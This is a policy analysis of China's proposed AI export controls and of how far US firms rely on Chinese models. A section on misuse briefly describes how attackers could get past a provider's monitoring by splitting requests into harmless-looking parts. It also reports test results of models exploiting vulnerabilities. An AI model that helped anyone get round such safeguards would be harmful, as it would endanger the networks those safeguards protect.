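Data sets are not among the four groups of AI technology that MOFCOM announced for the catalogue in October. The draft controls models trained on the state's "core" or "important" data, but not the data itself. A collection of difficult mathematics problems would presumably be neither core nor important, so a company could apparently still sell it to a foreign laboratory, unless officials treated it as part of a restricted training method.

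The ministries may have thought other laws were enough for the most sensitive material, since China already requires a security assessment before a company sends important data abroad. The ministries also seem to have wanted to allow training overseas. A Chinese company that transfers restricted technology to a computing centre it has built and runs abroad would get an automatic licence. Companies that rent servers, like the engineers in Malaysia, can't be sure of getting one.

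### Chip designs

Alibaba and ByteDance design chips but don't have factories to make them. A design starts as a description of what the circuits should do, written in something like a programming language. Software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. The company sends the layout to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. The foundry uses the layout to produce masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer of the chip onto silicon.

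The foundry therefore receives a complete plan of the finished chip, though usually not the original description or the software that programmers need to use the chip. An expert could work out much of the circuitry from the layout, but it would take a lot of effort. A foundry also has a strong commercial reason not to try. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, works for Apple, Nvidia and AMD and would lose their business if it misused their designs.

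The risk of theft alone is therefore a fairly weak reason for a ban. The United States' power to restrict which customers TSMC serves is a stronger one. US rules stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020, and since late 2024 Washington has also restricted its production of advanced AI chips for other Chinese customers. A Chinese ban would have added little for Huawei, although the Financial Times' sources named it among the designers concerned.

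They also named Qualcomm among the foreign producers, which is odd because Qualcomm designs chips and pays foundries to make them. Officials may also have been thinking of arrangements in which a foreign chip company completes a Chinese customer's design and orders the chips on the customer's behalf.

The Tom's Hardware article *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* called the foundry proposal perhaps the most controversial. A ban would guarantee orders for SMIC, China's largest foundry, and help pay for its research and expansion. But TSMC is clearly ahead of SMIC in manufacturing, so Chinese designers would get worse chips. They would also have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited advanced capacity.

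The ministries propose a much milder rule, which would restrict the design technology but grant automatic licences to companies that have their chips made abroad, as the ministry's spokesperson explained in CCTV News (央视新闻). The controls would not cover products made with the listed technologies, so Huawei could still sell finished AI chips to foreigners.

The chip entries cover designs for processors, flash memory (which keeps data when the power is off) and working memory, according to South Wind Window. Features that can make a design subject to the controls include a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or less, floating-point arithmetic, and advanced chip packaging or bonding. Global Times mentions designs for "2.5-dimensional" and "3-dimensional" AI chips. In a 2.5D design, several pieces of silicon sit side by side on a shared base that connects them, while in a 3D design they are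 stacked. Both shorten the distance that data has to travel, which matters for AI because chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives from memory.

South Wind Window considers these thresholds fairly low. Apple sold phones with 14-nanometre chips in 2015, and nearly every modern processor can do floating-point arithmetic. The rule would cover a large part of China's chip industry if one of these features were enough, but mainly AI chips and other advanced products if a design needed several.

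The magazine expects the rule to stop companies such as Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, the AI chip designer Cambricon and the memory maker CXMT from freely selling their design files and intellectual property abroad. It thinks the main purpose is to prevent foreigners from obtaining Chinese designs through joint ventures. A foreign partner might get the original description of the circuits and help from the engineers who wrote it, which is far more useful than the layout a foundry receives.

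Until the catalogue is final, chip designers have to decide for themselves whether a contract with a foreign manufacturer requires registration. The announcement covers technology in China that a company licenses for use abroad. A foreign foundry needs permission to use a designer's layout, even if only to fill that designer's orders, so a cautious designer would probably register.

### Computing clusters

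The draft also covers computing clusters, which neither newspaper's sources appear to have mentioned. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) lists large clusters among the technologies that could cause difficulties for Chinese AI companies expanding abroad. South Wind Window says the controls concern systems with more than 10,000 accelerator cards, the circuit boards that carry AI chips. They also cover technologies for connecting the chips at high speed, scheduling communication between them, keeping a training run going when equipment fails, and combining different types of chip.

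These technologies matter because each chip in a cluster typically works on only part of the data or part of the model, and the chips have to exchange results many times a minute. If the connections are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Failures are also common. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024 and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Without software that saves progress and restarts training quickly, the run would have lost much of its computing time.

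Combining different types of chip is especially useful in China, where companies often have both Nvidia chips bought before US restrictions tightened and newer ones from Huawei or Cambricon. Software that makes them work together well could also help a foreign customer with a similar mixture.

According to the magazine, a Chinese company would need a licence to supply a Gulf customer with the complete hardware and software plans for a 10,000-card centre, or to sell the source code of its cluster management software. If it built the same centre abroad and ran it itself, it could expect an automatic licence. The rule therefore makes it easier to sell computing services to foreigners than to help them run their own clusters.

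### Manus and the purchase of start-ups

A foreign buyer of a Beijing start-up would control its patents, source code and model weights without separate contracts, and could put its engineers to work on the buyer's own products. Grace Cassy, a witness before a UK parliamentary committee, argued that national security reviews of foreign investment should focus on control of a company's intellectual property and commercial direction, including its choice of customers.

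China's regulations define a technology export as a transfer out of the country through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A takeover can therefore count as an export, but officials have to show that technology has left or will leave China. This is difficult if the engineers have already moved abroad, as they had at Manus.

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and data analysis. It became famous in the spring of 2025, and that summer it moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company and planned to use its technology in products such as the Meta AI assistant. South Wind Window reported a price of between 2 and 2.5 billion dollars.

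Some people at first praised the sale as a sign of how ambitious Chinese start-ups had become, according to index.vn's *China to tighten inbound US investment into domestic tech firms*. Chinese ministries began to investigate within two weeks. The state planning agency and the Ministry of Commerce led the inquiry, and the authorities stopped two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China.

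In April 2026 the planning agency's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was again an independent company.

Beijing stopped the purchase through an investment review rather than the export catalogue, whose July 2025 edition had no entry for general-purpose agents. The draft would add one. Tom's Hardware reported that the acquisition limits discussed in July were partly meant to close the loophole that officials thought had made the Manus deal possible.

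If Manus had held a listed technology in China, the October registration duty would have alerted the ministry earlier, probably during the move to Singapore, months before Meta announced its purchase. But a start-up that leaves before developing anything on the list would have nothing to register.

When a purchase is ordered undone, shares and money are easier to return than what the buyer has learned. The public statements don't show what Meta learned about Manus's technology between December and August. The case probably had more effect on future foreign buyers, because it showed that Beijing can undo a deal even when the parent company is in Singapore.

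### Investment, funding and travel

The government has also tightened its control over investors, founders and engineers through separate State Council regulations on overseas investment, which came into force on 1 July 2026. According to the magazine South Wind Window, these regulations control where AI companies take their people and shares, while the catalogue defines which technologies count as core national assets. A start-up with no technology in the catalogue could therefore still need to comply with the regulations if its founders wanted to move it abroad. The magazine presents both the regulations and the catalogue as responses to deals like Manus's. The Fudan Development Institute in Shanghai had criticised companies making such deals for "washing" themselves of their Chinese origins.

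Earlier, in April 2026, news reports said the government would require some technology companies to get approval before accepting US capital. JBizNews' *China Moves To Block U.S. Investment In AI And Tech Firms* names the AI developer StepFun among the companies affected and says the requirement includes secondary share sales, in which an existing shareholder sells to a new one and the company receives no money. An early investor in StepFun could therefore need approval to sell its shares to an American fund.

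Officials have reasons to care about minority investors. Large shareholders often receive confidential information and may get a board seat, which gives them some influence over where the company moves and whom it sells to. Still, the evidence for the April requirement is weaker than for the Manus order, which the planning agency published. According to index.vn, neither the agency nor the companies had commented when Reuters asked about the requirement.

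These reports make it more plausible that officials discussed limits on who could fund AI start-ups, as a single Reuters source said in July. The source may have meant an extension or a formal version of the April guidance, but the October announcement contains no general limit on investors. An American fund could buy a small stake without triggering the registration duty, since control of the technology would stay in China.

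Experienced engineers can take much of a company's knowledge abroad without any files, because they know which training methods failed, how to recover a run that has gone wrong and what data improved the model. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), the government extended exit restrictions to private companies in May, requiring people in advanced AI work whom the authorities consider strategically important to get approval before travelling abroad.

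The permission requirement closes a gap that an export licence can hardly cover, because an engineer who takes a job in California isn't obviously selling or licensing anything. But officials can only refuse permission to people who are still in China, and Manus had moved its core staff to Singapore almost a year before the requirement came in.

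## What Beijing means by security

Chinese officials cite national security for measures as different as the proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology and the order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. Chinese law defines the term broadly. The National Security Law of 2015 counts economic development and other "major interests" as part of national security, and one of its articles calls for core technologies that China controls itself. Officials can therefore treat keeping Chinese companies ahead of foreign ones as a security aim under the law.

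For AI models, national security could mean at least three things. Officials may want to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. They may want to stop China's competitors from getting technology in which China is strong. Or they may want to control something other governments need, so they can trade it for concessions. The same measure can serve more than one aim, but each aim on its own would lead to quite different rules.

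| Question | To prevent misuse | To keep a technical lead | To have something to bargain with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models to restrict? | The dangerous ones, even if others have them | The ones competitors can't match | The ones foreigners most need |
| What to do about hosted access? | Allow it, but check and monitor users | Allow it, but stop users from copying the model | Keep the power to cut it off |
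| What to do about new open releases? | Test each model first and stop some | Stop the best ones | Stop those that foreigners would otherwise depend on China for |
| When to lift a control? | When the danger has passed | When others catch up | When the other side concedes something |

### Preventing misuse

The draft's two cybersecurity entries are the best evidence that officials worry about misuse. One would restrict AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read private files. Finding these mistakes also helps the program's maker, who can then fix them.

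The other entry would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code or "mutates" it, which means rewriting it to look different but do the same thing. Antivirus programs often recognise malicious files by familiar patterns, so code that keeps changing is harder to catch. Security companies use such tools to test their defences, but the tools have far fewer legitimate uses than those for finding vulnerabilities.

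The current catalogue restricts methods for both finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. The draft would move AI-generated malicious code to the prohibited class and leave AI-assisted vulnerability discovery in the restricted one, which would be consistent with officials judging malicious code the more dangerous of the two.

The ministry's spokesperson said malicious-code technology could harm China and the rest of the world if "non-state actors" or malicious entities obtained it, CCTV News (央视新闻) reported. Criminals who bought such a system from a Chinese company could use it against Chinese hospitals as easily as against American ones. Beijing would therefore have a reason to ban these exports even if it cared only about its own networks.

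### Chinese reactions to Mythos

Much of the Chinese concern about AI and hacking is about an American model, Anthropic's Mythos. It is meant for cybersecurity professionals, and in July 2026 only some trusted US organisations could use it. Reuters' sources said officials feared its potential to exploit software vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times, state media and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, had publicly voiced similar concerns. Zhou said China needed to develop its own Mythos. His company is a major supplier to government and business, so it could expect to profit from such a programme.

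By October, worries about Mythos had led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, AsiaOne reported. Later that month the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, published its first evaluation of AI agents that find vulnerabilities. 360's system, 图龙锋 (Tulongfeng), was the first in the country to pass, according to Sina's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026). The institute's 12 requirements cover the variety of targets, the complexity of the tasks, the degree of automation and the accuracy of the findings. Passing does not show how the system compares with Mythos.

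Fear of Mythos is a weak argument for export controls, because keeping Chinese models at home would not stop an American model from attacking Chinese networks. It is a much better argument for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in Chinese software, which a Chinese Mythos could help with. The fear could still have influenced the draft. After seeing what Mythos can do, officials may worry more about who gets a Chinese equivalent. Mythos also made such a model look like a strategic asset, which a government would want to keep from its rivals even if nobody misused it.

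China already treated knowledge of vulnerabilities as a strategic asset. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may pass unpublished ones to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. An AI system that finds vulnerabilities in large numbers would be valuable to Chinese intelligence agencies as well as to defenders. Restricting exports of such systems is therefore consistent with wanting both to prevent misuse and to keep an advantage.

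### Keeping a technical lead

State media presented the draft largely as protection for Chinese technology. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) described it as a signal of China's resolve to "protect core technologies". Analysts told Global Times that China used to rely on imported technology but now also exports its own, so it needs to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the newspaper that regular revisions could stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work.

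Some experts spoke of a lead, but Zhao Qiuyan, the machinery researcher, described the AI entries as a measure against proliferation, meant to stop anyone from using high-tech products to harm national security or international peace. State newspapers choose whom to quote, and a professor's explanation of a rule may differ from the officials' reasons for writing it.

The draft's text is better evidence. Its top-ten criterion and its promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced are both better suited to protecting a lead than to preventing misuse.

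The entries outside AI suggest the same aim. The ministry justifies the solar controls by citing the growing use of solar technology in aerospace and defence. But one control covers polysilicon production technology only if a single line can make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. Production on that scale lowers costs, but a small line could easily supply a military satellite programme.

In biomedicine, the draft would stop Chinese companies from selling certain cell and gene therapy platforms to foreigners but let them license the same platforms abroad. A foreign company could misuse a licensed platform about as easily as one it owned. The main difference is that under a licence, the Chinese owner keeps the rights and continues to earn from them.

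Some researchers have called for the catalogue to serve strategy more openly. They describe its management as "weak" and too slow and reactive for a country that now leads in frontier technologies, according to a summary on the website Personal Learnings. They propose three tests, modelled on American practice, for deciding which technologies to restrict. The October draft takes a similar approach, though no public evidence shows that its drafters used the proposal.

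The main problem with this explanation is that open releases get licences automatically. If Moonshot publishes its best model, every competitor gets it for free. Officials might answer that weights reveal much less than the methods and data behind them, and the draft does treat private transfers more strictly. But that answer wouldn't satisfy an official who wanted to keep the strongest models themselves in China.

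### Rare earths and bargaining

China has used export controls as a bargaining tool before, most clearly with rare earths, a group of 17 metals needed for the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, and other countries would need years to build enough refineries.

On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its trade restrictions on listed firms to companies at least half owned by them. Ten days later, MOFCOM announced several new export controls, including one on rare-earth items outside China, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The package also covered batteries and superhard materials, and blacklisted 14 foreign entities. Geopolitechs described the package as countermeasures aimed at the United States in *China's new restriction on rare earths*.

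After talks with American negotiators, the ministry suspended six of the announcements on 7 November, one day before its controls on rare-earth equipment would have taken effect. The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026. Chambers' *International Trade* advised companies to keep following the rules anyway, since the ministry had not abolished them. Two days later, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) also suspended part of the ministry's 2024 controls on dual-use exports to the United States, until 27 November 2026. Because officials can suspend a control for a year and then bring it back, they have something to offer in each round of talks.

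The ministry is also sometimes open about retaliating. On 5 August 2026 it tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States and took action against seven American companies, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies export controls. The ministry said American measures against Chinese equipment and companies had forced it to respond.

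No Chinese official has publicly described the AI entries as a bargaining tool. The spokesperson said the revision was not aimed at any country, and the draft contains no special rule for the United States. The view that Beijing wants the entries for bargaining is therefore an inference, based mainly on the timing and on what the ministry did with rare earths.

The ministries published the draft 25 days before the rare-earth suspension was due to end. They may have chosen the date to give Chinese negotiators one more thing to discuss, or the text may just have been ready by then. According to 玉渊谭天, officials had been preparing it since the first half of the year.

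AI models would also give China much less leverage than rare earths. A carmaker without magnets has to stop production, but most companies that lost access to Qwen could switch to another model within days or weeks, though perhaps at a higher price. Foreigners already have copies of many of the best Chinese models. The draft doesn't restrict hosted access, although cutting it off would affect foreign customers faster than any limit on installing new models.

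If foreign companies came to depend on hosted access, China could later use it as leverage, which would give the ministries a reason to keep it open for now. But almost any lenient rule could be explained this way, so the leniency is not good evidence of such a plan.

The draft might help Beijing more as a sign that it takes AI risks seriously. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. When the ministry's spokesperson explained the controls a month later, he or she called for joint work against the spread of dangerous AI technology and the loss of control over it. Beijing can more credibly ask other governments to restrict their companies if it restricts its own.

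Beijing also gains more from having controls to trade if the United States is willing to trade its own for concessions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a US choice between a "transactional approach" to China and strict enforcement of US controls on chips and computing power, but presents a middle path as more likely.

### If misuse is the worry, why is the draft so lenient?

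Under the draft, a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack wouldn't need a private copy of a Chinese model, because they could send requests to a restricted model through an API or download a newly published one. If officials mainly feared misuse, they would probably address both routes.

The best argument for leaving hosted access alone is that the provider can monitor it. Alibaba can scan requests to Qwen for signs of an attack, refuse the suspicious ones, close the accounts that sent them and keep records for investigators. If users find a way around the safeguards, Alibaba can correct the model for everyone at once.

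Monitoring has limits, however. Someone looking for vulnerabilities to fix asks much the same questions as someone who wants to exploit them, and an attacker can split a task into parts that each look harmless. The provider also may not know who the user is when requests come through an intermediary such as OpenRouter.

The draft also doesn't appear to require any monitoring. The spokesperson said the controls don't cover API access, and didn't make this exemption conditional on identity checks or safeguards. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in China, so they don't cover a service offered only to foreigners. Alibaba has commercial reasons to prevent serious abuse, but a smaller company competing on price may spend less on preventing it.

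In June, the US Commerce Department used export law to supervise an online service, an approach that Mayer Brown called novel. Officials could reply that export law is the wrong tool for this purpose, but MOFCOM had this recent example to follow and chose a narrower rule.

The lenient treatment of open releases is harder to defend, because nobody can monitor users who run their own copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls work only when applied at the right points. For an open model, the last such point is just before release, when the draft would grant a licence almost automatically.

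Z.ai delayed one such release, the weights of GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk. It said that the model's cyber abilities had grown faster than expected late in training. In tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 turned a software vulnerability into a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a version of the model that worries Beijing, did so in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The difference of six is small enough to be due to chance.

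In a second test, with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of what a program did next in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in its cyber tests. Anthropic's tests show that anyone with enough computing power can now download a model with abilities close to those that alarmed Chinese officials in an American model. Anthropic ran the tests in isolated environments, so they don't show how often either model would succeed against a company with working defences.

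A developer can try to make a model less dangerous before publishing it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing the cyberattack material from its training data lowered the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to TNW. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement.

The small effect isn't surprising, because a model that is good at programming can read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it and test its guesses, and much of hacking consists of these skills. Moonshot could hardly remove them without making the model worse at ordinary programming, which is what many customers want it for. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material. Removing that material makes misuse somewhat harder for people with little skill or money, but probably not for a well-funded group.

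Another argument for open releases is that defenders need strong models too. Chinese companies can't use Mythos, and a hospital or small software firm may not be able to afford a specialist system from 360. With a downloadable model, these organisations can search their own code for vulnerabilities without sending it to anyone. However, organisations with old equipment may need months to fix a vulnerability after finding it, and an attacker with the same model can exploit it in the meantime.

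The ministry could also say that the most dangerous technology falls under the ban on malicious-code systems, which cannot be licensed. That argument holds for specialised attack tools. But if the ban also covered general-purpose models that can write attack code, it would stop many of the open releases the ministry says it wants to encourage. If it doesn't cover them, the "non-state actors" in the spokesperson's warning can keep downloading these models. Such groups gain more from the downloads than a foreign government does, since a government can usually pay for its own model.

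The ministries could do more about misuse without ending open releases by requiring a cybersecurity test before they grant the automatic licence. The state institute that evaluated 360's system has some experience with such tests. But a thorough test would take days or weeks, and the ministry has promised to approve open releases almost as soon as developers apply.

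## How far US companies rely on Chinese models

American companies use Chinese AI models heavily, but that does not necessarily make them dependent. A company depends on a model when few others can do the same work at a similar price and switching to one of them would take a lot of time or money. The usage figures that newspapers quote provide little evidence of either condition.

### What OpenRouter's figures cover

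The best-known figures come from OpenRouter, which counts the tokens each model on its service handles. In July 2026 CNBC published OpenRouter's data for US companies. According to Quartz (2026), these companies had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. The average was 11% over the previous twelve months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

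Estimates later that month were higher. According to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), Bloomberg put the share at roughly 60%. Wallstreetcn reported a record of about 58%, with a brief rise to 63% in the first week of July. CNBC's series may have ended just before that rise, or the analysts may have counted different customers.

The newest figures are worldwide and don't separate out US companies. In the week to 22 November, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones handled 19 trillion. These two totals seem to leave out models below ninth place, so the Chinese share was at least 53% but could have been much higher. One DeepSeek model handled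 31% of all tokens.

OpenRouter's data excludes what companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and what they run on their own servers, so a bank with a large Anthropic contract may not appear at all. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that OpenRouter's users lean towards independent developers. People who join a service for comparing models are also probably quicker than most to try a cheaper one.

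Tokens also differ greatly in price. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). A company that uses DeepSeek to sort emails and Claude for programming could send most of its tokens to DeepSeek and still spend most of its budget on Claude.

### Other measures of business use

Vercel, a web hosting company, and Databricks, which sells data software, run similar gateways for their customers. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports Vercel's figures, and Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports Databricks' figures. The Databricks index covers more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).

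The investment firm Menlo Ventures based the estimates in its annual report on business AI, *2026* (2026), on a September survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, combined with other material. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) summarises the results. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, can see what its customers pay, and it counts businesses that buy from model-serving platforms, which run models from many developers. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) gives Ramp's July figure.

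| Businesses covered | What the figure measures | Latest share | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's customers (Kitson) | Tokens sent to open-weight models | 56% (August 2026) | Not given |
| Databricks' customers (Blake) | Tokens sent to open-weight models | 30.9% (November 2026) | 7.3% (July 2026) |
| US enterprises (岳) | Tokens sent to open-weight models | 19% (September 2026) | 11% (September 2025) |
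| US enterprises (岳) | Spending on open-weight models | 4% (September 2026) | 6% (September 2025) |
| Ramp's AI-buying customers (Nolan) | Businesses paying a model-serving platform | 6.1% (July 2026) | 4.5% (January 2026) |

These figures include open-weight models from every country, but Menlo estimates that Chinese models account for 89% of US enterprises' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61%, while Meta's Llama, the leading American family, accounts for 7%. Chinese open models would therefore make up about 3.6% of what US enterprises spend on models (89% of 4%).

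Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe that businesses prefer to pay for closed models. Its figures are at least consistent with each other. It estimates that a million tokens cost an average of $0.13 on open models and $0.70 on closed ones. At those prices, open models' 19% share of tokens would account for about 4% of spending, which matches Menlo's spending estimate.

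Ramp is also sceptical. Its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 96.4% of Ramp customers that used model-serving platforms in June also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. These customers spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for the median business that buys any AI. They are heavy AI users who add cheap models for particular tasks, and nearly all could turn to an American supplier they already use. However, Ramp's measure misses companies that run Chinese models on their own machines or through a large cloud provider.

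That omission could be large. In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), Lambert, who tracks open models, calls every available measure of their adoption very imprecise. He says he hasn't seen the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, break down usage by type of model.

Download counts are even harder to interpret. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts cumulative downloads of Chinese open models at 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025. But one company can download the same model thousands of times, because automated systems often fetch a new copy whenever they start a server, while another may download it once and use it for years. The counts are also worldwide, so they include downloads outside the US.

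### Which companies use them, and for what

Lindy, a start-up that sells an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude entirely with DeepSeek in June 2026. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, expected the switch to save millions of dollars within months, and eWeek reports that the cost of running Lindy's models fell by 90%.

Other companies train Chinese models further for their own products. The legal software company Harvey built its model Tenet on Kimi K3, and Nolan reports that Tenet outperformed Kimi K3 and two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on complex legal tasks. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document review that had previously run on Claude. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

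A company's presence on a list of Chinese models' users is weak evidence that it relies on them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said that the company relied heavily on Qwen, for example. But Sinolytics reports that in 2026 Airbnb told CNBC that its AI ran mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones was "limited". Airbnb may have changed suppliers, or it may have wanted to play down a relationship that had become politically awkward, but its customers noticed no interruption in either case.

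### Chinese models on American servers

Airbnb added that it used Chinese models only through certified US-based providers. A company that uses DeepSeek's weights through an American host can keep its data in the United States, and DeepSeek can't cut off its access.

OpenRouter's published shares group tokens by the nationality of the model's developer and don't show where the servers are. Many start-ups use hosting companies to keep their data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3.

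Some US companies deal directly with Chinese providers. DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of trending software vendors in June 2026, according to The Decoder (2026). Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said these customers were paying DeepSeek itself and sending data through its platform, but he doubted the trend would last. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, its adoption among US companies reached 0.3% but soon fell to 0.1%.

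### A monthly bill

Price is the main reason for choosing a Chinese model. OpenRouter's data specialist Justin Summerville told CNBC that open Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Suppose an American retailer has an AI assistant that handles 100,000 customer conversations a month. In each conversation, the model reads 10,000 tokens, including help pages and earlier messages, and writes 2,000. The retailer pays for 1 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month. The table uses summer 2026 list prices from The Executive Brief, Nolan, Sinolytics and Park (2026).

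| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $11,000 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2,280 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (Z.ai) | $0.15 | $0.50 | $250 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | $0.14 | $0.28 | $196 |

GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 are the fairest pair to compare because they compete for similar work. The retailer would save $8,720 a month, or about $105,000 a year, by using GLM-5.2 instead of GPT-5.5. The two Flash models are even cheaper, but they are built for speed and low cost, so OpenAI's small models are a fairer comparison for them.

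List prices can mislead, because one model may write far more tokens than another to finish the same task. The testing company Artificial Analysis instead runs the same ten evaluations on each developer's strongest model and adds up the cost. In May 2026 the total was $4,811 for Anthropic's model, $3,357 for OpenAI's, $1,071 for DeepSeek's, $948 for Moonshot's and $544 for Z.ai's, according to GMT8 Press. By this measure, OpenAI's model cost about three times as much as DeepSeek's and six times as much as Z.ai's.

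The gap has probably changed since then. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. In November Kharazian found that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens had fallen 21% in a month (*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The best open models are not always very cheap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the price of the strongest one in September at 60% of the leading closed model's.

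### How hard it is to switch

Switching models can take an afternoon if the use is simple. Most providers accept requests in much the same format, and an OpenRouter customer only has to change the model's name. In the first full week after GLM-5.2 came out, the number of Vercel customers using it grew about eightyfold, according to Vercel's Harpreet Arora. Customers who can adopt a model that quickly can usually also replace it quickly.

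Switching models takes more work the more a company has built around its current one. A prompt that makes one model give polite, brief answers may make another give long, unfocused ones, so engineers have to rewrite and retest it. An agent that uses a dozen internal tools may call them in the wrong order after the switch. eWeek notes that some start-ups have spent months writing code and prompts around particular Chinese models, and describes replacing those models as an engineering project with a cost.

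Companies such as Harvey would have the most to redo if they switched models. Harvey can't move the training it added to Kimi K3 into a different model, because that training consists of small changes to K3's weights. It could reuse its training examples, which are probably the hardest part to replace, but it would have to train the new model on them and test it on legal work again. Harvey has already made a similar switch from American models to a Chinese one, having previously built its product on customised models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

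In a Menlo survey from mid-2025, only 11% of teams had changed AI model provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider, according to BigDATAwire. Switching may have been expensive, or most teams may have been satisfied. The rapid growth of open models on Databricks in late 2026 makes satisfaction a more plausible explanation, at least for companies that use a gateway.

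### Who would lose what, and how soon

**Beijing cuts off hosted access.** This restriction would take effect fastest, though the October draft doesn't include it. American customers of DeepSeek's own service would lose it the same day. Those using an open-weight model could switch to a US host running the same weights, probably within days. Customers of a closed model such as Qwen4-Max would have to choose another model and adapt their software, which might take weeks. Airbnb and others using models hosted on American servers would keep their service.

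The remaining hosts might struggle with the extra demand at first. The most popular DeepSeek model on OpenRouter handled 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or about 107 million a second worldwide. If Chinese servers handle much of that, other hosts would need many more AI chips to replace them, and might raise their prices until they had enough.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing new weights, nobody would lose a working product. Thomson Reuters could keep using its version of Qwen for years, but Cursor would fall behind its competitors much sooner. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If closed models kept improving at the same pace, a company that stayed with the last Chinese release would be about 16 months behind after a year.

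Hosted access could reduce this loss if it continued. Lindy could use a new DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own service, but it would have to send its customers' data to a Chinese company. Harvey couldn't train a hosted model however it chose, because it wouldn't have the weights.

**Beijing restricts only private transfers, not published weights.** The October draft proposes roughly this. It would make little difference to the American companies named above, because they use public weights or hosted services. A US company that wanted to run a closed model such as ERNIE 5.0 on its own servers could choose an open one instead of waiting for a licence, and there is no sign of much American demand for such private copies.

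### Would costs rise?

*China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Reuters as expecting that limits on Chinese models would probably raise costs for many businesses. Menlo's average prices, with 19% of tokens going to open models, imply that US enterprises pay about 59 cents per million tokens overall. If they moved all their open-model use to closed models at 70 cents, the average would rise by roughly 18%.

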